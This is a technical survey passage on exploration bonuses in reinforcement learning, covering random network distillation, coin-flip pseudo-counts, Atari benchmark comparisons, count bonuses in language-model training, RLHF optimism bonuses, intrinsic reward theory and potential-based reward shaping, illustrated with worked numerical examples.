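RND has a partial Bayesian interpretation. Drawing a random function from a prior and training another function to cancel it on the observed data produces something like a sample from a posterior. The squared remainder, averaged over many outputs, estimates the posterior variance. Burda and colleagues describe the bonus as uncertainty about predicting a function that is zero everywhere. In Bayesian linear regression with known noise, the variance for this zero function can equal the variance for the reward, because posterior variance depends on which inputs the agent has seen and not on the values it observed there.

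The argument that such samples approximate a posterior relies on an analogy with linear regression, and the variance estimate also assumes that the samples are unbiased. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) studies the connection to Bayesian inference. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that, in practice, how quickly RND's bonus shrinks with repeated visits depends on how the network happens to learn.

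*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) estimates visit counts without a density model. Each time the agent visits a state, it flips $d$ fair coins, scored as $+1$ or $-1$, and trains a network to predict the results from the state. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction is their average over all visits to that state. The average of $n$ flips has an expected square of $1/n$. After three visits, for example, the average is $\pm1$ with probability 1/4 and $\pm\tfrac13$ with probability 3/4, so its expected square is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac19 = \tfrac13$. The bonus is the square root of the average square over the $d$ coins, which approximates $1/\sqrt n$. With 20 coins, the estimate of $1/n$ is typically off by about 30 percent when $n$ is large.

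For a linear model, the expected square of the output equals the posterior variance in Bayesian linear regression with a flat prior and unit noise. If rewards are linear in the same features, this bonus is roughly proportional to the reward part of the variance bonus. With a deep network, the correspondence is only approximate.

Lobel and colleagues' method recovered true counts in two small visual tasks where other pseudo-count methods failed, and it outperformed RND on a set of continuous control tasks with sparse rewards. On Montezuma's Revenge, it only matched the established bonuses, though its performance fell more slowly than RND's as transitions became noisier.

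### The same bonuses on a single agent

By 2019, reported scores on Montezuma's Revenge had risen from near zero to 400,000, but each new bonus came with a different learning algorithm, amount of training or set of rules for the game. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, therefore added several bonuses in turn to one agent, Rainbow, which combines a number of improvements to DQN. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, trained for 200 million frames and averaged five runs. Noisy networks, which explore by adding learned noise to the network's weights, served as a comparison without a bonus. These are the scores on the seven games that researchers had classified as hardest to explore:

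| Game | ε-greedy | CTS | PixelCNN | RND | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,555 | 1,646 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,684 | 3,025 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
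| Pitfall! | -5 | -7 | -11 | -2 | -16 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses raised the score six- or sevenfold, but the newer ones were no better than CTS. On the other six games, none of the three had a clear advantage over $\epsilon$-greedy, and all of them did worse on Gravitar. Scores on Private Eye vary too much to rank the methods. For example, the CTS agent averaged 10,081 halfway through training, almost twice its final score.

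The bonuses also brought little benefit over the full set of 60 games, where losses on some games roughly offset gains on a few others. Ali Taïga and colleagues then tuned CTS and RND on five other games, in case the focus on Montezuma's Revenge had made the agents explore too much, and reached the same conclusion. Extending training to a billion frames did not help on the hard games either, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

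One possible explanation is that Rainbow already replays surprising experiences more often, so it learns from a rare reward without needing a bonus to lead it back there. The comparison leaves out features that the original methods used alongside their bonuses, such as RND's separate value estimates for the bonus and the task reward. It is therefore good evidence that these bonuses alone do not improve a strong agent, but weaker evidence about complete systems built around them.

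Later work suggests that how an agent represents the screen matters a great deal. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) keeps one strong agent fixed and varies both the bonus and the learned representation it uses. The resulting system set new records on a group of eight hard Atari games and solved Pitfall!, on which every agent in the table scored below zero.

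### Which guarantees survive

If the density model is a table of frequencies, a pseudo-count is a visit count, and MBIE-EB's guarantee applies as long as the agent counts state-action pairs and solves the planning problem. The Atari agents don't solve the planning problem, and their bonus depends only on the state. *#Exploration* also uses a state-only bonus and argues that the policy may be random enough to try most actions anyway. In the bandit with a safe arm and a risky one, there is only one state, so a state-only bonus adds the same amount to both arms and the agent never tries the risky one.

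When the model generalises, the bonus can still shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, because pseudo-counts are eventually proportional to real counts under the conditions of the limit theorem. Optimism is harder to preserve because the factor of proportionality differs between states. Where pseudo-counts are 3.8 times too high, the bonus coefficient would have to be almost twice as large to compensate. The theorem does not bound the error for states the agent has never visited. It also assumes that state frequencies converge, which may not happen while the agent is changing its policy.

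Neural density models violate the theorem's assumptions, and Lobel and colleagues note that no comparable guarantee exists for bonuses based on prediction error. The PAC-BAMDP guarantee does not apply to any of these methods, because they maintain no posterior over MDPs.

### Counting answers in language-model training

Since 2025, researchers have also used count bonuses to train language models to reason. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and is rewarded if the answer is correct. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) shows that this training makes the answers less varied, even on questions the model has not yet solved. Eventually, the model in training has solved fewer of the training questions than the original model solves with the same number of attempts.

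There are far too many possible texts to count, but their samples contained fewer than 50 distinct final answers per question on average. They therefore gave each answer $a$ to a question $x$ a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(x,a)}$, where $N(x,a)$ is an ordinary visit count, the number of times the model had given that answer to that question.

The bonus consistently increased the number of training questions that the models solved. On new questions, it improved results significantly for only one combination of model and dataset. Song and colleagues point out that the usual argument for $1/\sqrt n$ does not apply here, because that bonus compensates for error in an average of noisy results, and a single check settles whether a mathematical answer is correct. A variance bonus with a prior over deterministic rewards would fall to zero after one attempt. Song and colleagues suspect that repeating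 wrong answers hurts the model on new questions.

They obtained better results by subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer the model has given fewer than four times and negative for one it has given more often. This variant improved nearly all their test measures, as did another that penalises repeated answers within the same batch. They note that subtracting a constant does not change the average direction of the update. The improvement may therefore come from the noise of finite samples, or from an additional rule that cancels the bonus when every answer in a batch is correct.

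Other researchers have tried to measure the novelty of the reasoning itself. *CDE* (2025) first grouped texts by hashing numerical summaries of them, but found that the groups did not separate different lines of reasoning, and replaced the counts with novelty signals from the model. *Count Counts* (2025) combines coin-flip counts with a simplified uncertainty Bellman equation. In a language model, the transitions are known exactly, since the next state is the text so far plus the chosen word or word fragment, so only uncertainty about the reward has to be propagated. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) cites the theory of count bonuses as the foundation for its method, but the regret bound it relies on is for bandits.

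### A bonus that leaves the learned policies unchanged

Language models also learn from human preferences. People choose between pairs of responses, a reward model $r$ learns to predict their choices, and the policy $\pi$ maximises the predicted reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$J(\pi,r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

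Some researchers tried to make this process optimistic by training the reward model both to fit the choices and to maximize the best achievable value, $\max_\pi J(\pi,r)$. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that adding this value as a bonus does not change the set of policies that training can produce.

Human choices reveal only differences in reward. Suppose the reference model gives two responses with equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\lambda = 1$. The best policy gives the first response 73 percent of the time, and the bonus term is 0.62. Adding 10 to both rewards raises the bonus term to 10.62, but the difference between the rewards is still 1, so the policy and the fit to the human choices do not change. The bonus can therefore grow without limit even if the reward model never favours an unexplored response.

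The result depends on this freedom to shift all rewards together. If the rewards had to average zero over some fixed distribution of responses, the bonus would again affect the policy. Li and colleagues show that replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with any of several other penalties also lets the bonus affect the policy, but in the wrong direction, towards responses that the reference model already gives often.

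They propose a corrected bonus that raises the probability of responses that are rare under the reference model, and in their experiments it generally did better than training without a bonus. But rarity is only a rough substitute for uncertainty. A response can be rare because the reference model has already learned that it is bad. The posterior variance of its reward would then be low, so a bonus based on that variance would be negligible.

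## What an agent paid a bonus is maximising

A planner treats an exploration bonus exactly like task reward, so an agent with a bonus pursues a different goal from the one its designer cares about. The agents in this literature maximise a sum of rewards and bonuses that they will not actually receive, and this goal changes after every observation.

### The objective at a single step

Suppose the agent is in state $s_t$ and has the belief $b_t$. It takes the first action of the policy $\pi$ that maximises

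$$J_t(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big(R(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}) + B(s_{t+k},a_{t+k},b_t)\big)\Big]$$

The expectation is over imagined futures in which the agent follows $\pi$ and transitions occur with the mean MDP's probabilities $P(s'|s,a,b_t)$. The states and actions change with $k$, but the belief stays at $b_t$. After the agent acts and sees the result, it computes $b_{t+1}$ and maximises $J_{t+1}$ instead.

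When a plan returns to the same state-action pair, the planner therefore counts the full bonus again on every visit, although the bonus would shrink each time. If the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt n$, the count is 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, the planner values the bonuses from repeating one action for ever at $\beta/(1-0.95) = 20\beta$. The agent would collect only about $6.7\beta$ as the count rose, or $3.2\beta$ if the bonus were $\beta/n$.

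The planner's figure is three to six times too high as a forecast of reward. It makes more sense as an allowance for error, because an agent that misjudges an arm's average reward makes the same error on every pull. The optimism proofs for MBIE-EB and the variance bonus use it this way.

The second peculiarity is that the objective changes as the agent acts. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and another always gives 0.4, the agent has tried each once, and the bonus is $0.3/\sqrt n$. The internal rewards are 0.8 and 0.7, so the agent plans to pull the better arm forever. After two more pulls, that arm's internal reward is 0.673, and the agent switches to the other arm. It tries that arm once, returns to the better one for five pulls, and then switches again. Only the bonuses cause these switches, since the agent's estimates of the arms' rewards are correct from the start and never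 change.

No fixed reward over states and actions explains this behaviour, because in a problem with one state, an agent that maximises such a reward and strictly prefers one arm will prefer it every time. The internal reward can be written as a fixed function of state, action and belief, and Sorg uses a similar form, with an "internal state" that summarises the agent's history. But the agent does not maximise the sum of that function over its lifetime, because the planner holds the internal state constant.

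Within a single plan, the bonus has a simpler interpretation. Caron and colleagues point out that adding it amounts to maximising task reward while requiring the plan to collect a minimum total of exploration reward. The coefficient $\beta$ is then the rate at which the plan gives up task reward to meet a higher minimum. As the agent learns and the bonuses shrink, the same $\beta$ generally produces less exploration.

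### Pay for ignorance and pay for learning

To see what the bonus rewards when the planner makes no mistakes, let the planner foresee how the belief will change:

$$W(s,b) = \max_a\Big[R(s,a) + B(s,a,b) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a,b)\,W(s',b')\Big]$$

This agent has one stable objective, the expected discounted sum of task reward and the bonuses it will actually collect. Finding its policy is as hard as finding the Bayes-optimal one, so the agent is no use as a computational shortcut, but it lets us separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of the frozen belief.

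Over $N$ visits to one pair, starting from a count of 1, the two count bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n} \approx 2\beta\sqrt N, \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\beta}{n} \approx \beta\,(\ln N + 0.58)$$

Suppose an agent receives a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt n$ on its $n$th visit to a state-action pair. Without discounting, it maximises its total task reward plus roughly $2\beta\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ summed over all pairs, where $N(s,a)$ is the final visit count. Because of the square root, the agent collects more bonus by spreading its visits across pairs. A thousand steps divided equally among ten pairs give a total bonus of about $186\beta$, compared with $62\beta$ if they all go to one pair. The bonus never reaches zero, however much the agent knows. The millionth visit to a pair still adds $\beta/1000$, and the total grows without limit.

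An agent could instead earn reward for becoming less uncertain. Let $U(b)$ measure the uncertainty in a belief, and let the reward for a step be $U(b_t)-U(b_{t+1})$. The intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big(U(b_t)-U(b_{t+1})\big) = U(b_0)-U(b_N) \le U(b_0)$$

The total cannot exceed the uncertainty the agent started with. The table compares the three kinds of pay for a single pair, in multiples of $\beta$. In the last column, $U$ is $\beta/\sqrt n$ itself:

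| Visits | Bonus of β/√n | Bonus of β/n | Pay for the fall in β/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 18.6 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 198.5 | 9.8 | 0.99 |

With discounting, the terms no longer cancel exactly, and the total becomes

$$U(b_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,U(b_t)$$

Uncertainty now enters with a minus sign, so the agent loses pay for each step on which it remains ignorant. With a count or variance bonus, it gains pay for being ignorant about what it is doing. (Potential-based bonuses restore the exact cancellation by discounting the later term.)

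An information-gain bonus rewards learning, with the entropy of the belief as $U$, but only if the planner updates the belief as it plans. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The first toss yields one bit and later tosses yield none. A planner that keeps its belief fixed assigns ten bits to a plan of ten tosses, although there is only one bit to learn.

### A switch that reveals everything

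In this illustrative example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, an agent has ten steps and does not discount rewards. At each step it can do safe work for a reward of 0.6, run a machine, or press a switch. The machine gives a reward of either 1 on every run or 0 on every run, with equal probability, and the agent does not see these rewards until the end. Pressing the switch uses up a step and gives no reward, but a lamp then shows green if the machine's reward is 1 and red if it is 0.

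The Bayes-optimal agent presses first. In half of all cases it then runs the machine for 1 per step, and otherwise it does the safe work for 0.6 per step. Its expected total is $9 \times 0.8 = 7.2$, compared with 6.0 for doing only the safe work.

With both coefficients equal to $\beta$, the variance bonus for a run is $0.5\beta$, because the machine's average payment has a standard deviation of 0.5. The bonus for a press is $\sqrt{0.25+0.25}\,\beta$, or about $0.71\beta$, because the probability of each of the lamp's two colours has a standard deviation of 0.5. After one press the agent knows everything, and all bonuses are zero.

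With $\beta = 3$, the planner that freezes the belief assigns 2.12 to a press, 2.0 to a run and 0.6 to safe work, so it plans to press the switch ten times. After the first press, the bonuses vanish and the agent makes the best use of what it has learned.

The planner that foresees its own learning knows that a press will end its income from the machine. If it presses first, it expects an internal reward of $2.12 + 7.2 = 9.32$. If it runs the machine nine times and then presses, it expects $18 + 2.12 = 20.12$. So it puts off the press until the last step, when the information is worthless:

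| Agent | Presses the switch | Expected task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | At step 1 | 7.2 |
| Frozen belief, β = 3 | At step 1 | 7.2 |
| Frozen belief, no bonus | Never | 6.0 |
| Foreseen belief, β = 3 | At step 10 | 4.5 |

The better planner earns the least task reward. No value of $\beta$ suits both planners, because the one with the frozen belief presses first only if $\beta$ is above 2.41, while the one with foresight does so only if $\beta$ is below 0.51.

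Rewarding the agent for learning would remove its reason to wait. It would receive the same learning reward whenever it pressed the switch, so it would press at once for the sake of the task reward. But it could still seek useless information. With one step left, it would press the switch if the reward for doing so exceeded the 0.6 from safe work.

The hidden payments keep the example short. If the agent saw very noisy payments instead, it would learn only a little from each run, and the result would be almost the same. The example requires a prior that links the switch to the machine, because with an independent prior for each pair, only running the machine could reduce the agent's uncertainty about it. The Wumpus agent that kept mapping pits after finding the wumpus was also collecting bonuses for being uncertain.

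### Internal reward as a designer's tool

If the internal reward were a statement of what the agent ought to achieve, the switch would be a serious objection to it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, reject that reading. They separate the reward that guides the agent from the measure by which the designer judges it, and define the optimal internal reward as

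$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{task reward earned by the agent when } r \text{ guides it}\,\big]$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards the designer is willing to consider and the expectation covers the environments the agent may face. They call the designer's measure "fitness", because they also use the framework to explain how evolution could have made play and exploration rewarding for animals.

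If $\mathcal{R}$ includes the task reward, an agent does at least as well at the task with the optimal internal reward as with the task reward. Sorg explains that an agent without limits already earns as much task reward as possible, so a different reward cannot help it. A bonus can help only an agent that plans, remembers or models its environment imperfectly.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this by varying how many steps ahead an agent could plan. The agent ate worms that appeared at the ends of three corridors. Each time it ate one, another appeared in a different corridor. The agent could always see the worm, but it sometimes had to plan eight steps ahead to reach it. The internal reward combined a reward for eating with a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently, and the experimenters searched for the best combination at each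 planning depth.

With no planning, the agent acted at random whatever its reward. At a planning depth of eight or more, the task reward alone was optimal. At depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have. This is direct evidence that the bonus helps because the agent's planning is limited.

The best internal reward can look quite unlike the task. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues put an agent in a small grid with two boxes in random corners. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of the 54,000 reward functions they tried gave a hungry agent $-0.01$ when it had just opened a box and $-0.05$ otherwise. With this reward, the agent practised opening empty boxes and was ready when the food appeared.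 Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open more of the time, but those agents ate less.

The best internal reward does not always favour uncertainty. Sorg tested an agent that could not tell apart two positions inside a dark room, so its model of the room stayed wrong however often it went there. A bonus for prediction error would have drawn the agent back. The best internal reward combined a small $1/n$ bonus (coefficient 0.047) with a large penalty for places where the agent's predictions failed (coefficient $-0.963$). With this reward, the agent learned to walk around the room rather than enter it, and its task reward rose from 0.014 to 0.090 per step, close to that of the best policy that avoids the room.

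In the switch example, a bonus with $\beta = 3$ exactly compensates for a planner that ignores future learning, but does harm once the planner takes that learning into account. A designer who improves the planner therefore has to choose the bonus again.

The framework does not make it easier to tune a bonus for an unfamiliar environment, since the experimenters found the best rewards by running agents many times. The best reward can also be sensitive to the length of the agent's lifetime. In one of Sorg's experiments, an agent could eat bait, which was easy to learn, or use the bait to catch fish, which was harder but yielded more. The best reward led the agent to eat bait when its lifetime was 25,000 steps and to fish when it was 26,000.

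Sorg's thesis offers a partial remedy called PGRD, which adjusts the coefficients of the internal reward during the agent's life. PGRD estimates how a small change in each coefficient would affect the agent's choices and, through them, the task reward. It then adjusts the coefficients in the direction that increases the task reward. Like other gradient methods, it finds improvements near its starting point and may miss better coefficients farther away.

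### Rewards defined on beliefs

The planner that accounts for its own future learning solves a decision problem in which the reward depends on the belief, and such problems have their own theory. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state and acts on a belief about it. A BAMDP is the special case in which the hidden part is the MDP itself. The reward in an ordinary POMDP depends on the state and the action. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) replaces this reward with a function $\rho$ of the belief, because some tasks consist of reducing uncertainty, and calls the result a ρPOMDP.

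They proved that if $\rho$ is convex, the optimal value function is convex too, so planners can approximate it with linear pieces, as they do in ordinary POMDPs. Convexity also means that the agent never has a reason to avoid free information. Its current belief is the average of the beliefs it might hold after its next observation, so a convex value function is, on average, at least as high after the observation as before it.

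Posterior variance and entropy are both concave functions of the belief, so their negatives are convex. Variance is concave because the variance of a mixture of two beliefs is the average of their variances plus a term for the difference between their means. The square root of the variance, which the variance bonus uses, is also concave. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent that earns this bonus, and such an agent can prefer less information.

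In the switch example, suppose someone offers to tell the agent before the first step whether the machine pays. Accepting the offer would raise the Bayes-optimal agent's expected total from 7.2 to 8.0, but it would lower the expected internal reward of the agent with foresight and $\beta = 3$ from 20.1 to 8.0, so that agent would decline.

When learning is itself the goal, a reward on beliefs can express that goal directly. In *Active Learning of MDP Models*, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues derive rewards for an agent that has to learn an MDP's transition probabilities, using three measures of how well it has learned them. Planning with such rewards still requires looking ahead to how the agent's beliefs may change. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) does this by random sampling and proves that one of its two planners converges.

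### Bonuses that fade to zero

A distorted objective matters less if the distortion is temporary. Caron and colleagues prove that an information-gain bonus fades if the prior gives some weight to models arbitrarily close to the true one and the data are sufficient to distinguish the true model from others. The belief then concentrates on the true model, the information gain from a further transition tends to zero, and the value of a policy under the internal reward tends to its value under the task reward.

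The decay can be slow. For continuous states and a Gaussian process prior, a standard prior over smooth functions, they give a rate of

$$n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $d$ the number of dimensions of the states and actions together, and $\alpha$ the smoothness of the true transition function. With $d = 4$ and $\alpha = 2$, this is $n^{-1/4}$, so reducing the bonus tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data. The rate applies to passively collected data, and an agent that chooses its observations well may do better.

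Bonuses for prediction error have no such guarantee, because noise can keep the errors high for ever. Information gain avoids this by subtracting the noise. Before the agent sees the next state, its expected value is

$$H\big[P(\cdot\,|s,a,b)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}\Big[H\big[P_\theta(\cdot\,|s,a)\big]\Big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The formula takes the unpredictability of the next state under the average model and subtracts the average unpredictability under the individual models. What remains is the disagreement among the models. Caron and colleagues estimate it with a set of neural networks and add it at every step of an imagined trajectory. The networks do not change along the trajectory, so the planner counts the same information repeatedly, as in the example of the coin.

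The theorem describes what happens as data accumulate, but the agent chooses where to collect them. It may therefore stop visiting part of the environment before its belief about that part has concentrated on the truth, as Kolter and Ng's unlucky bandit agent does.

A bonus can also fade without being an information gain. For example, $\beta/\sqrt n$ tends to zero as the visit count $n$ grows, even though its sum over visits is unbounded. Over $N$ visits, the bonus averages about $2\beta/\sqrt N$, so its effect on the agent's average reward disappears in the long run.

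### When an accurate model is the goal

Some agents have no task reward for a bonus to distort. Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *Bayesian κ-Explorer for Minimax Model Estimation in MDPs*, want an agent to estimate every transition probability well, and judge it by the pair it knows least about. With an independent Dirichlet prior for each pair, the expected squared error of the agent's estimate is exactly the posterior variance:

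$$V(s,a) = \frac{1-\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a,b)^2}{\alpha_0(s,a)+1}$$

The agent's entire reward for a visit is $V(s,a)^\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is at least 1. At the start of each episode, it computes these rewards and plans in the mean MDP with the belief frozen. It follows the resulting policy for the whole episode, then updates the belief, rewards and policy. Each plan must also give every state-action pair a minimum share of the visits.

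This looks like pay for ignorance, and yet it produces learning. To see why, let $d(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the agent spends on a pair and $c(s,a)$ the true value of the numerator above. For $\kappa = 2$, the agent is trying to increase

$$-\sum_{s,a}\frac{c(s,a)^2}{d(s,a)}$$

which rises as the agent shifts its visits towards pairs that are hard to estimate. The slope of this expression with respect to $d(s,a)$ is $(c(s,a)/d(s,a))^2$, which is approximately proportional to the reward $V(s,a)^2$. The reward therefore measures how much a little more time on the pair would improve the overall result. Maximising it with a frozen belief is one step of hill climbing, and updating it after each episode prepares the next step. Because the prior is independent across pairs, no switch can wipe out the uncertainty about a pair that the agent has not visited.

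A larger $\kappa$ makes the agent favour the pairs with the highest variance more strongly. If one pair has twice the variance of another, its reward is twice as large for $\kappa = 1$ and 32 times as large for $\kappa = 5$. Gu and colleagues prove that, after enough steps, the largest variance is at most $\eta^{-1/\kappa}$ times its value under the best possible allocation of visits, plus terms that shrink faster. Here $2\eta$ is the minimum share of visits in each plan. With $\eta = 0.0005$, the factor is 2,000 for $\kappa = 1$, about 2.1 for $\kappa = 10$, and 1.08 for $\kappa = 100$. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and that no transition is deterministic.

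Gu and colleagues tested values of $\kappa$ from 1 to 100 on simplified versions of three standard control problems with 100 to 400 states, averaging over 20 runs. With the largest amounts of data, every value gave a lower worst-case error than all the comparison methods, including random actions and methods that spread visits evenly. On the pendulum problem, however, moderate values sometimes reduced the error faster or further than the largest. They suggest that an agent with a very large $\kappa$ may use strong pushes to rush to the least-known states and neglect the weaker pushes it could have tried on the way.

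## Bonuses that leave the Bayes-optimal policy unchanged

An agent that anticipates its own learning may delay a useful observation to keep collecting a bonus for being uncertain. Some bonuses cannot have this effect, because whatever the agent gains from them is later deducted from its reward. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends an older theory of such bonuses to agents that learn while they act.

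### Potential-based shaping

The older theory deals with reward shaping, which means adding rewards that guide an agent towards a goal. These added rewards can instead keep the agent from reaching the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress. It rode in circles to collect that reward repeatedly and did not go to the goal.

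Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus. In their scheme, the designer gives every state a number $\phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Suppose the potential is 0 at the start and 10 next to the goal, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Moving next to the goal earns 9. Moving back costs 10, which is worth 9 after one step of discounting, so riding in circles earns nothing. Over $T$ steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

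$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is bounded, the first term on the right vanishes as $T$ grows. The bonus then changes the value of every policy by the same amount, $-\phi(s_0)$, so the best policy stays the best. In tasks that end, the potential must be zero in every final state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of any other form may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows more about the MDP.

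### Potentials over the agent's whole history

A potential over physical states cannot reward learning, because an agent that returns to a state knowing more gets the same potential as before. Lidayan and colleagues therefore define the potential on the history $h_t$, the full record of states, actions and rewards up to time $t$. The history determines the belief, so the potential can depend on what the agent knows as well as where it is. The bonus is $\gamma\,\phi(h_{t+1})-\phi(h_t)$, and the same cancellation gives

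$$\mathbb{E}[\text{task reward plus bonus}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{task reward}] - \phi(h_0)$$

for every way of learning and acting, where both totals are discounted. Their main theorem states that a bonus preserves Bayes-optimality in every BAMDP if and only if it has this form. A policy that falls short of the optimum by some amount with the bonus also falls short by exactly that amount without it.

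The theorem needs a condition that the printed definition leaves out. A history has only one predecessor, so for any bonus $F$ whatever, one can work out a matching potential step by step:

$$\phi(h_{t+1}) = \frac{F(h_{t+1})+\phi(h_t)}{\gamma}$$

For a bonus of 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.95$, this potential starts at 0 and reaches about 3,360 after 100 steps. The leftover term $\gamma^T\phi(h_T)$ tends to 20, the full discounted value of the bonuses, so the bonuses do not cancel. Bahrpeyma lists a bounded potential among the conditions for the ordinary theorem over an infinite horizon. Potentials over histories need a limit on growth, because without one every bonus would count as leaving the optimal policy unchanged. The potential can still grow slowly, as long as $\gamma^T\phi(h_T)$ tends to zero.

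The proof that no other form is safe is by counterexample. Let $F$ be a bounded bonus. For each history $h$, let $-\phi(h)$ be the discounted total of bonuses the agent would collect by repeating one idle transition, which gives no task reward, forever from $h$. If $F$ does not have potential form, then on some transition from $h$ to $h'$ it equals $\gamma\phi(h')-\phi(h)+\Delta$, with $\Delta \neq 0$. Suppose the agent can either take that transition and then idle forever, or idle immediately, and that idling immediately gives $\Delta/2$ more task reward. If $\Delta$ is positive, idling immediately is better by $\Delta/2$ without the bonus and worse by $\Delta/2$ with it. If $\Delta$ is negative, both comparisons are reversed, so the bonus again changes which route is optimal.

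In this counterexample the agent knows the MDP completely, and the bonus is a fixed function of the history. A variance bonus computed from the agent's own prior would be zero here, so the proof does not show that such a bonus is harmful, although the example with the switch and the machine does.

### Value of information and value of opportunity

Potential form makes a bonus harmless, but whether it helps depends on the potential. The ideal choice is the Bayes-optimal value $V^*$ itself, since an agent could then act optimally by looking only at the next reward. Lidayan and colleagues split this value into two parts, which a designer can try to approximate separately:

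$$V^*(s,b_t) = \underbrace{V^*(s,b_t)-V^*(s,b_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,b_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth if the agent had learned nothing since the start. The value of information is how much the agent's experience changes that value.

In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed where eating is worth 21 per step. It can crawl to a nearby bush at a cost of 5. Eating there is worth 150 per step with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and one attempt settles which. With $\gamma = 0.95$, staying on the weed for ever is worth 420. Trying the bush, and returning if it is bare, is worth 600. The definitions give these values:

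| Situation | Bayes-optimal value | Value of opportunity | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the weed, bush untried | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| On the bush, not yet tried | 637 | 637 | 0 |
| On the bush, food found | 3,000 | 637 | 2,363 |
| On the bush, no food found | 394 | 637 | -243 |

The value of information can be negative, because bad news lowers the caterpillar's prospects even though it leads to better decisions. Its average over the two outcomes is about 18.

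A planner in the mean MDP calculates an expected reward of 15 per step on the bush and never leaves the weed. It omits the discounted expected rise in the value of information, which is 16.8 for the first attempt to eat from the bush. Adding this as a bonus to the reward of 15 would give the bush a value of $31.8/(1-0.95)$, or about 637, which is the Bayes-optimal value.

Lidayan and colleagues class visit counts and information gain as signals of the value of information, rewards for approaching a goal as signals of the value of opportunity, and the variance bonus of Sorg, Singh and Lewis as a signal of both. A bonus misleads the agent when its signal does not match the actual value. For example, a television with endless new channels would keep a count bonus high without offering useful information.

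### Potentials that only rise

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms do not search for the best way to learn. They search for a good policy for one MDP, episode after episode, while the history and its potential keep changing. The second theorem in *BAMDP Shaping* covers this case. In an episode of $N$ steps that starts at training step $t$, the shaped return of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \phi(h_t) + \gamma^N\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi(h_{t+N})\big]$$

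where $G$ is the discounted task reward for the episode. A policy can gain an advantage from the bonus only by raising the potential before the episode ends. If the potential never falls and is bounded, it must eventually stop rising by any noticeable amount. After that point, if the algorithm finds the policy with the highest shaped return, that policy is within $\epsilon$ of the optimal policy for the true MDP.

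The theorem doesn't establish when that point comes, and the algorithm still has to find the best policy. The theorem also requires episodes of equal length, so when an episode ends early, the designer has to add at once the bonuses that would have accrued during the missing steps.

### Bandits, levers and Mountain Car

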